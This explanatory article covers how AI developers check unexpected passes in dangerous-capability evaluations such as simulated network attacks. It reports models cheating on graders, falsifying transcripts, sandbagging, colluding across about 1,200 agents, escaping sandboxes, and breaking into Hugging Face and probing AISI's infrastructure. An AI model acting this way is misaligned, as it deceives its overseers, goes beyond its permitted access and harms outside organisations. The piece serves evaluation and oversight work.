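# Unexpected results in dangerous-capability evaluations: how AI developers verify them and whom they tell

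## What an unexpected result is and why it is hard to handle

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test their models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. The teams running these evaluations expect the model to fail some tasks, but occasionally it passes one of them. Such a result may be very important, but it may also be wrong.

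In an invented example, a developer is partway through training a new model. Its evaluation team tests whether the model can start from a foothold on a simulated company network and reach a protected database, over dozens of steps and without human help. The team has planted a secret string of characters in the database, and the model passes if it submits that string. Before testing, the team recorded a 5% chance that the model was capable of completing the attack. It runs the test once overnight, and in the morning the log contains a pass.

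The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has seen a jump in cyber capability larger than its trend estimates implied. It built a simulated corporate network attack called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps, which include reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts; the next best model completed 16 steps on average. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5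 had both substantially exceeded that trend.

### Runs, graders and thresholds

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and recommends several per task, because a model's behaviour varies between attempts. The transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did during the run, including its commands and the replies it got. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run counts as a pass. In the invented case, it is a short program that compares two strings, so a pass in the log shows that the grader received the right string but not how the model got it.

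Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that a team uses to bring out what a model can do, and it can change a score greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer-overflow bugs, a common kind of memory fault. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Any forecast about a model is therefore partly a forecast about elicitation, and a surprise may mean only that somebody increased the computing budget. AISI gave the models it tested up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text in which models read and write) per attempt on "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

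Passing a hard task does not by itself make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. It recommends measuring how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular outcome. The simulated network represents that path to harm.

A developer must act on such a result if it shows that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has set in advance as requiring stronger safeguards or a halt. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two levels.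 A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whatever the release plans. (By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) If the model in the invented case has reached the Critical level, the developer is already late in adding safeguards, because the model is still in training.

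Even a genuine pass rarely settles that question, because developers define thresholds by what a model could do in the real world. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI concluded from the Mythos Preview result that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

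### Ability, a faulty test or cheating

A surprising pass has three possible explanations: the model has the ability, the test is faulty, or the model cheated.

In a genuine pass, the model has the ability and the transcript shows it carrying out the attack: it maps the network, steals a password, gets onto the next machine and eventually reaches the database. Barnett and Thiergart treat such a pass as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. One success in several attempts is enough to establish this, and an attacker who can retry easily may not need a higher success rate.

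A faulty test can produce a pass without any wrongdoing by the model. For example, the secret string might be in a backup file that the model opens during ordinary work. An engineer who logged in to fix a crashed machine might have left an administrator's session open, unknowingly doing the hardest step for the model. Or the grader might accept incomplete work. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs at the data company Scale AI and distinguished these false passes from cheating. They recorded a violation only if the transcript gave evidence that there was a concrete bypass, that the model knowingly chose to use it, and that it bore on the grade. If any of the three was missing, the pass was still unearned, but they did not hold it against the model.

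AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides the cases into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On one hacking benchmark, Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the paper, found models searching the internet for published solutions. On another, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability.

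It is hard to distinguish a faulty test from cheating, because a model usually needs a fault in the test to cheat. The distinction is even harder to make in cybersecurity evaluations, where the task is to break into computer systems and only the rules determine which machines the model may attack.

Much hangs on how leaky the test is, as some arithmetic on the invented case makes plain. Suppose that a model with the ability would finish the attack in 3 runs out of 10, as Mythos Preview did, and that a model without it would get a false pass in 4.8% of runs, the share of runs that Hamin and Edelman attribute to cheating on the server-crashing benchmark. By Bayes' rule the team's 5% then becomes

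(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.048) ≈ 25%.

If the false-pass rate is 0.3%, Hamin and Edelman's figure for the benchmark with the internet searches, the same pass raises the 5% to about 84%. These numbers are only illustrative, because neither rate comes from a long network attack and Hamin and Edelman offer both as lower bounds. But a sensible team could arrive at either end of that range based on one line in a log.

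The team also cannot assume that its last model's false-pass rate applies to the new one. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 24% of the passed tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. They found none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They warn that the test conditions differed between models, which makes the figures descriptive. Even so, such large changes between successive models are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a stable false-pass rate.

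The measured result can also depend on how evaluators explain the unexpected behavior. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR scored the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

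### When a void score still needs escalation

If the transcript proves that the model cheated, the capability score is invalid, and a tired team may be tempted to fix the loophole, rerun the task and tell nobody. That is sometimes fine. If the model found the answer in a public blog post, for example, the team has learned little except that the test was poorly isolated.

Other cases call for escalation to people with more authority or different expertise who can order action. AISI describes a cyber task that no model could solve because its staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. It did no damage. The run did not measure the intended skill, but it was still a security incident, and AISI says the attempt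 could have succeeded against less carefully built systems.

A cheating run can also demonstrate more ability than the task required. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as relayed by CSIS, they used a previously unknown vulnerability. An evaluator who only voided the score for cheating would have missed the most important capability finding of the exercise.

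A model's behaviour also matters, separately from its skill. METR reported that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these attempts, but said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less visibly. Someone outside the evaluation team has to weigh a finding like this, and can do so only if the team passes it on.

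### How a surprising failure differs

A model can also fail a task that everyone expected it to pass. The team should look into that too, but a failure doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability the way a genuine pass sets a lower one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

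A surprising failure usually has a more mundane cause than a surprising pass. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all of many attempts at a task, the most likely cause is that the task is broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list missing tools, refusals and scoring bugs among the causes of scores that are too low. One scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% weaker than it was. They also list sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a good result in physics would bring a penalty and that it should therefore answer wrongly. A surprising failure crosses no threshold and obliges nobody to act, so a team can easily leave it unexamined.

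### Two errors and who pays for them

The team that logged the pass can err by raising an alarm over a false pass or by keeping quiet about a genuine one.

A false alarm mostly harms the developer. Engineers stop their other work, a training run may pause, and a release may be delayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases. Evaluators also lose credibility, since colleagues who lost a week to a false alarm caused by a leaked string may listen less closely the next time. Some outsiders are affected too, such as security staff elsewhere who would have used the model for defence.

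A developer that stays silent about a genuine pass suffers little at first, because its work goes on as planned. But the model then runs under safeguards chosen for a weaker one, and the risk falls on organisations that do not know about the result. The model could attack their networks at the direction of someone who misuses or steals it, or in the course of a test, as happened to Hugging Face. An intrusion cannot be undone, whereas a developer that raises a false alarm can withdraw it the next day with some embarrassment.

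This asymmetry is a reason to lean towards speaking up early. Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice for safety monitoring. They say that when the dangerous event is rare and people can easily check each flagged case by hand, evaluators should design the search to miss as little as possible and accept false positives. The second condition holds only partly in the hypothetical case, because a run with a budget of tens of millions of tokens leaves a transcript that takes a long time to read. And if every unexpected pass stopped work across the company, colleagues would soon stop listening to the evaluators, or the evaluators would become reluctant to report.

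### Provisional notice and alarm

Much of the difficulty goes away once the team distinguishes a provisional notice from an alarm. A provisional notice is an early message to named people that a result has appeared and that the team is still checking it. An alarm is a statement that the team believes the result and that it calls for action beyond the evaluation team.

In the invented case, a provisional notice could read, "The grader passed last night's run of the network-attack task. We had estimated a 5% chance that the model has this ability. Nobody has read the transcript yet, and a leak or cheating could explain the pass. We will write again by six this evening." This notice stays true even if the pass turns out to be false, so the team would have nothing to retract. An alarm might read, "We believe that the model can complete the attack, and we ask you to restrict access to it today."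 To write that, the team needs grounds to rule out a faulty test and cheating, or at least to think them unlikely.

OpenAI's public statements about Astra in 2026 moved through similar stages. In August, Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on preliminary internal evaluations. A week later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI wrote that it now believed the model met the threshold. These public announcements covered a whole body of testing, so they are very different from a note to a colleague about one run. But OpenAI had stepped up its testing of safeguards and security controls while it was still saying that it could not rule out the Critical level,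 and provisional notices exist to allow that kind of early precaution.

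## Checking whether the pass is genuine

The team in the invented case has sent its provisional notice and promised to write again by six. It cannot settle everything by then, so it should begin with the evidence that could disappear during the day.

### Saving the evidence

The team should first copy the checkpoint that passed the evaluation. If training is continuing, a developer that keeps only some of its checkpoints may soon delete that one. Without the copy, if a later checkpoint failed the same evaluation, the team couldn't tell whether the original pass was false or the model had changed.

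The team also needs to know the exact prompts, tools, token budget and any safety filters used in the test. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one setting can matter. Its benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a real software flaw. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must develop it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off. Under default prompting, the filters blocked every attempt when they were on, usually before the model had used any tools. Anyone who reran the test without noticing the filters would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

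Logs are easy to lose. OpenAI was running ExploitGym internally in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the models' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that most transcripts lacked a small part of the model's activity, partly because the containers (the models' isolated working environments) had reset and erased recent history. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, which a team checking a network attack needs to match a step in the transcript with a login or connection elsewhere. The investigators had to reconstruct the times, and they tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

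A saved checkpoint is of little use for verifying a result if nobody may run it. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal research prototype, and METR could not query it. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just broken into another company, but a developer can decide beforehand which few people may run such a model and under what isolation.

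The checkpoint alone is also not enough to recreate a run. OpenAI's models had left messages for one another on a shared internal server, so a fresh copy in a clean environment would have run without those messages. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI preserved a compromised server's storage when it took the server offline in early July. An evaluation team should likewise copy any shared service that the model could write to.

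### Reading the transcript

The transcript usually shows how the model got the secret string. A reviewer can follow the attack from machine to machine and see whether the model did the difficult steps itself. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, often describes cheating openly. OpenAI found that the chains of thought in the July runs were highly explicit about the models' attempts to deceive the grader.

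The reviewer should read the transcript from the beginning and find where the expected answer first appears. METR describes models that had already obtained the answer illegitimately and were looking for a way to make their success look legitimate. Their output included the concern that a grader would check for this by searching for the answer's first appearance. Someone who read only the last hour of such a run might see a convincing attack.

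Investigators cannot always read every transcript. METR and Redwood had six days to go through about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One reader overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the model they were reading about. For example, one failed to make clear that a model had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description.

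The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, since other copies of it had taken part in the attack. They still say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help. A team with one surprising pass is better placed because its members can read the hard steps and every mention of the secret string themselves, and use a model, preferably not the one that passed, to search the rest.

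### Falsified transcripts

Even a careful reading fails if the model has altered the transcript. METR and Redwood found that models had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, making them show actions the models had not taken. An automated search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, but it missed some cases the investigators already knew about, so they expect the real number to be somewhat higher. At least 20% of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had expressed a clear interest in tampering.

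All the falsification the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot. The models were testing whether the technique worked, and the investigators found no run in which a model had faked a long series of actions to earn a pass. They could have missed very good falsification, but they argue that they would then expect to find some of middling quality too, and they found none. The 7% also does not estimate the rate in ordinary evaluations, because OpenAI selected these transcripts for their links to the incident.

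The models tried to fool an automated grader that they expected to read their transcripts, and METR saw no case in which they reasoned about fooling people. But a person who reads the same transcripts sees the same false entries. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that it received from OpenAI and took to be the real record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

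Similar behaviour has appeared elsewhere. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these, agents fabricated results or tried to cover up what they had done.

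Developers therefore need logs that the model cannot reach. METR found that some models could edit or delete the log files inside their own containers, although the models recognised that the authoritative record was elsewhere. Moving the transcript to a safe server solves only part of the problem, because the transcript contains whatever the model's machine reports. A model that controls the machine can make it send false reports, which the server then stores.

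The team needs a second record, made by equipment that the model does not control. In the invented case, the system that hosts the simulated network is outside the machines under attack and could record every connection. If the transcript shows the model entering the database at 3:10 a.m., that record should contain a matching connection. Connections that appear in the record but not in the transcript would be a more serious finding than a false pass. The record may also be unreliable if the model breaks into the system that keeps it. OpenAI's models gained control of further internal systems after the period that METR studied, and METR could not rule out that the models altered logs there.

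### Grading the run by a second method

The string comparison in the invented case needs to be paired with a second check, like the one Wang and colleagues built into ExploitGym. A model first has to capture a flag, a secret string that it should be able to reach only by running unauthorised code. An AI judge then reads the transcript, and the run counts as a success only if the judge decides that the model used the specified flaw. The table gives the results for the four models that captured the most flags.

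| Model | Flags captured | Successes after judging | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |

Without the judge, GPT-5.5 would have had 90 more successes. Many of these runs still demonstrated hacking skill. Wang and colleagues most often saw a model find a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switch to it. More rarely, a model abandoned the specified flaw as useless and searched the software for new ones. The researchers regard this as an important sign of capability in its own right, so a team that rejects such a pass should record what the model did instead.

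AI judges also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had two experts label a sample of runs and compared the labels with the verdicts of two AI judges. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts on all 58 usable runs. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched them on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. The two judges agreed on 93.9% of 313 further results, and people decided the rest. Only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview runs, so that model's 157 successes were checked less than GPT-5.5's 120. Any judge that works from the transcript will also be misled if the transcript is falsified.

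OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym left out the second stage. METR reports that within hours the models had a general way to produce the expected answer without the intended solution, and that OpenAI's grader did not check whether a model had used the specified flaw. A model could therefore have passed by submitting that answer. Many held off because they had read about the judge in the ExploitGym paper and wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using it, so they spent days trying to deceive it.

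The missing check mattered most on tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws used in the tasks may be impossible to exploit, and METR cites their estimate that 30–40% are. The benchmark does not have a known solution for every task, so it cannot confirm that every task is solvable.

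A pass on an impossible task is necessarily false, but if a model had suddenly passed one of the 198, the log would have looked like a breakthrough. A team should therefore find out early whether anyone has ever shown that the task can be done. In the invented case, a security engineer could carry out the attack by hand before any model attempts it. This would prove that the attack is possible, but not that the model carried it out.

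### How much the scoring of cheating can change a result

After a reviewer finds cheating, evaluators still have to decide how to score the run. METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

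Each estimate is also very uncertain. The lowest, 11.3 hours, comes from METR's standard method of counting cheating attempts as failures and has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The estimates vary so widely partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to do the work without cheating.

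METR therefore looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and at the long-term trend, and came to believe that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also thinks that the general prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats, which is another reason to save both. In the invented case, if the team finds cheating, it should record that the run did not measure the intended skill. Entering it as a failure would suggest that the model had tried the attack and could not do it.

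### Graders that reject correct work

A grader can also fail a model that has done the task properly. This matters when a pass is unexpected because earlier models failed. If the grader wrongly rejected their work, the new model may be no better than they were.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this fault in a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious faults in the tests or the task description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. One test required a function with a specific name that the task description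 never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not specify.

Human reviewers had already missed these faults once. When OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024, three experts examined each candidate task to remove unfair ones. The later audit concentrated on tasks that models kept failing, so it provides little evidence of how many passes were false.

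Both kinds of error turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers identified insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%. A team that relies mainly on AI to inspect its graders may therefore miss many of the faults that cause false passes.

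Evaluators can regrade some old failures along with the new pass to check whether earlier models were graded correctly. Suppose two earlier models had reached the protected database in the simulated network but submitted the secret string with an extra space at the end. A strict comparison would have failed them both. The new model's pass would be genuine but not an advance over those models, and the error would be in the 5% forecast.

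### Looking for leaked answers

If a model finds an answer during the run, the transcript should show it. The model may instead have learned the answer in training, which might leave no search or suspicious file for a reviewer to notice.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these tasks required an option that the task description did not specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that a particular version of the software had introduced that option. It could have learned this from the published release notes, so memory could explain the unexpected pass.

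To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to elicit details they should not have had. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the problem text. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

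A test like this is more convincing when it finds evidence of memorisation, because a model may fail to recite a solution under questioning and still benefit from having seen it. Even a model that can recite a solution might have been able to work it out unaided. Dates provide another clue. Wang and colleagues examined one attack by GPT-5.4 in detail and noted that the flaw first became known after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised a report of it.

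The simulated network in the invented case is private, which makes the model less likely to have seen the test in training, but the developer's own training data could include an old transcript of the test or an internal document describing it. Using a new random string for every run prevents the model from memorising the string, although it may still remember the route through the network. The string must also be one that the model cannot work out for itself. In July, OpenAI's models did work out the string.

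### Checking network access and tools

The settings file records the access the team meant to give the model, but the model may have had more. According to OpenAI, the July evaluations had no direct internet access, and models were supposed to install software through an internal server. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the public internet. Anyone who checked only the settings would have ruled out an online source for the answers.

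The team should trace every service the model could contact, and everything those services could contact in turn. At OpenAI, permissions varied between workloads, and some workloads had limited web access through another internal service. A team can easily bring along access that nobody remembers when it copies a configuration from one project to another.

Traffic through an approved service can look normal, so someone has to check the service's own records. METR and an OpenAI researcher did this for the part of the server that held the message board. From a sample of entries, excluding the messages themselves, they judged that over 90% were connected with cheating on cyber tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. An evaluator could have learned a lot from a quick look at those records. However, clean records from one service do not rule out cheating through another.

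Evaluators need to check a model's tools as carefully as its network access. A model that finds a working administrator password in its environment has a tool that nobody listed. If a real attacker would not have that password, the team may learn little from the pass about the attack it wanted to study.

### Asking whether the model had help

In the invented case, somebody should check who logged in to the test machines overnight and ask them what they did. Login records can show that someone was present, but usually only that person can explain why. Their answers may be incomplete, particularly if several people worked on the system and each remembers only a small repair.

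People also help a model before the run, through the task description and the prompt. ExploitGym gives the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default withholds the official fix, which would reveal the cause. Wang and colleagues can add or remove each piece of information to measure how much the guidance matters. They also note that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file that the other models lacked. Such help is legitimate as long as the team reports it. A pass with detailed hints is evidence of what the model can do with those hints, and the original forecast may have assumed it would have none.

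A model can also get help from other copies of itself. In the July runs, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate shared files, findings and ways to cheat. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

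If one of those agents had recorded a surprising pass, its transcript might have shown it receiving a crucial piece of information but not how another agent had obtained it. The team would have to trace the message back to the run that sent it. Its conclusion would then depend on the threat. The pass is false for a single model working alone, but an attacker could also run hundreds of copies, so the group's achievement may be a real danger.

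### Repeating the review outside the team

The people who built a test know what they expected to see, and they may have grown used to its faults. A reviewer from another team should therefore receive the saved files and the task rules, and reach a verdict before hearing what the builders concluded. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers similarly judged each suspect task from its description, tests and reference solution before using the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, while the automated pipeline found 200. Disagreements between the engineers and the pipeline about the type of fault helped OpenAI see where its categories were uncertain.

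Reviewers from outside the company are more independent, but they depend on the material it gives them. METR and Redwood began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At their request, OpenAI later provided 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search, which led them to expand and revise their report substantially. Until their third visit, they also thought that a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of the models' project, when it was the name of an agent.

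OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also disclosed that it considered how the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction judgements. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its separate evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not change any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

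Before agreeing with OpenAI to investigate the July incident, METR had called for broader access than it later received. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data would also help check a surprising pass, because it could show whether training had rewarded the same shortcut before. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower one sooner. The team in the invented case could at least ask a colleague from another group to read the transcript that afternoon.

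## Repeating the task and varying the conditions

While a colleague reads the transcript, the team in the invented case can run the task again. A rerun shows whether the grader records another pass, but not why, because a faulty test can produce passes as regularly as a capable model.

### What a second pass adds

The team's forecast gave the model a 5% chance of being able to complete the attack. Suppose that a model with this ability gets a recorded pass in 60% of its runs, and a model without it in 5%. By Bayes' rule, one pass raises the 5% to

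(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%.

The 60% is double the rate in the earlier calculation and equals the highest completion rate AISI had reported for "The Last Ones" by May 2026.

Now suppose that the rerun passes too. If false passes occur at random, so that one run has no bearing on the next, a model without the ability is very unlikely to get two in a row. The team squares both rates and gets

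(0.05 × 0.60²) / (0.05 × 0.60² + 0.95 × 0.05²) ≈ 88%.

Many faults, however, are not random. A secret string left in a backup file will still be there on the second run. If the cause of the first pass, whether skill or a leak, was certain to produce a second, the rerun adds no information and the probability that the model has the ability stays at 39%. If the model finds a leak every time, but a model with the ability would fail 40% of its reruns, a second pass lowers that probability to about 27%. An unbroken series of passes on a very hard task is therefore a reason to inspect the test again.

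The team usually doesn't know whether a false pass would repeat. If it thinks half of all false passes come from faults that recur every time, two passes raise the probability that the model has the capability to only about 42%, barely higher than after one pass. If the team can reduce that share to a tenth, two passes raise the probability to about 72%. Spending an hour ruling out a persistent fault can therefore be more useful than running the task again for another night.

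The best rerun changes everything a leak would depend on without changing the skills the task requires. In the invented case, an engineer could rebuild the network with new passwords and machine names, move the database, plant a new string and make sure nobody logs in during the run. A model that can carry out the attack should succeed on the rebuilt network about as often as on the old one.

### When the reruns fail

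A few failures are not enough to show that the first pass was a fluke. The table gives, for several true success rates, the chance of five failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in ten runs, and the number of runs the team needs for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

| True success rate | Five failures in a row | At least one success in ten | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
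|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 29 |
| 30% | 17% | 97% | 9 |
| 60% | 1% | over 99.9% | 4 |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing five reruns in a row. If that is the kind of ability the team has in mind, the first pass raises its estimate that the model has the ability from 5% to about 10%, and five failures then lower it only to about 7%. Five failures are good evidence that the model does not usually succeed, but they do little to rule out occasional success.

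When estimating the success rate from reruns, the team should leave out the original pass. The team is repeating the task only because that run passed, so including it would push the estimate up. The pass is still evidence that the model can succeed at all.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how much uncertainty remains even after ten attempts. The first checkpoint AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, is about 11% to 60%. AISI reported in May that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. The interval for that result is about 31% to 83%. Chance could easily account for the difference (Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37). "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement because only the newer checkpoint finished it.

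Partial progress is more informative than a count of passes. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts, including those that never reached the end. If the invented model's failed reruns all get within a few steps of the database, the first pass looks like a good run by a model that consistently comes close. If they all stall at the first stolen password, the team should ask how the original run got past that point.

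A reviewer also has to find out why each rerun failed. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it and the problem has little to do with ability, for example when the software cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real failure. METR asks evaluators to repair spurious failures and run the task again, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. It calls an intermediate group "tradeoffs", where the obvious fix would help on this task but might do harm on others. One of its examples is a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

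METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses and had not used them in a full evaluation when it published them. They are still useful when a model unexpectedly passes a task, because a team that follows them will not count crashes and refusals as failures.

### One success in several attempts

Evaluators often report whether a model succeeded at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

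This is the right figure for an attacker who loses nothing by failing. Every attempt on a simulated network starts afresh, but a real company's security staff may notice the first failed attempt and close the stolen account, making the second attempt harder. A criminal who can pick from thousands of poorly defended companies gets many independent tries, but a criminal targeting a particular bank may get only one.

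False passes accumulate in the same way. A model that lacks the ability but has a 5% chance of a false pass on each run has a 40% chance of at least one recorded pass in ten runs. If the team hears only that the model "passed at least once in ten", its initial 5% estimate that the model has the ability should rise to about 12%, compared with 39% after a pass in a single planned run. An engineer who reports a pass should therefore say how many attempts came before it.

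The team can also mislead itself by deciding when to stop based on the results. Suppose it hopes the pass was a fluke and reruns the task until failures outnumber passes, counting the original pass. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, the team has a 24% chance of reaching that point within four reruns, and a 44% chance of eventually reaching it if it sets no limit on reruns. The team would then report that the model fails more often than it succeeds. A team hoping for a breakthrough can make the opposite mistake by rerunning the task until it gets a second pass. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a model that lacks the ability has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 reruns.

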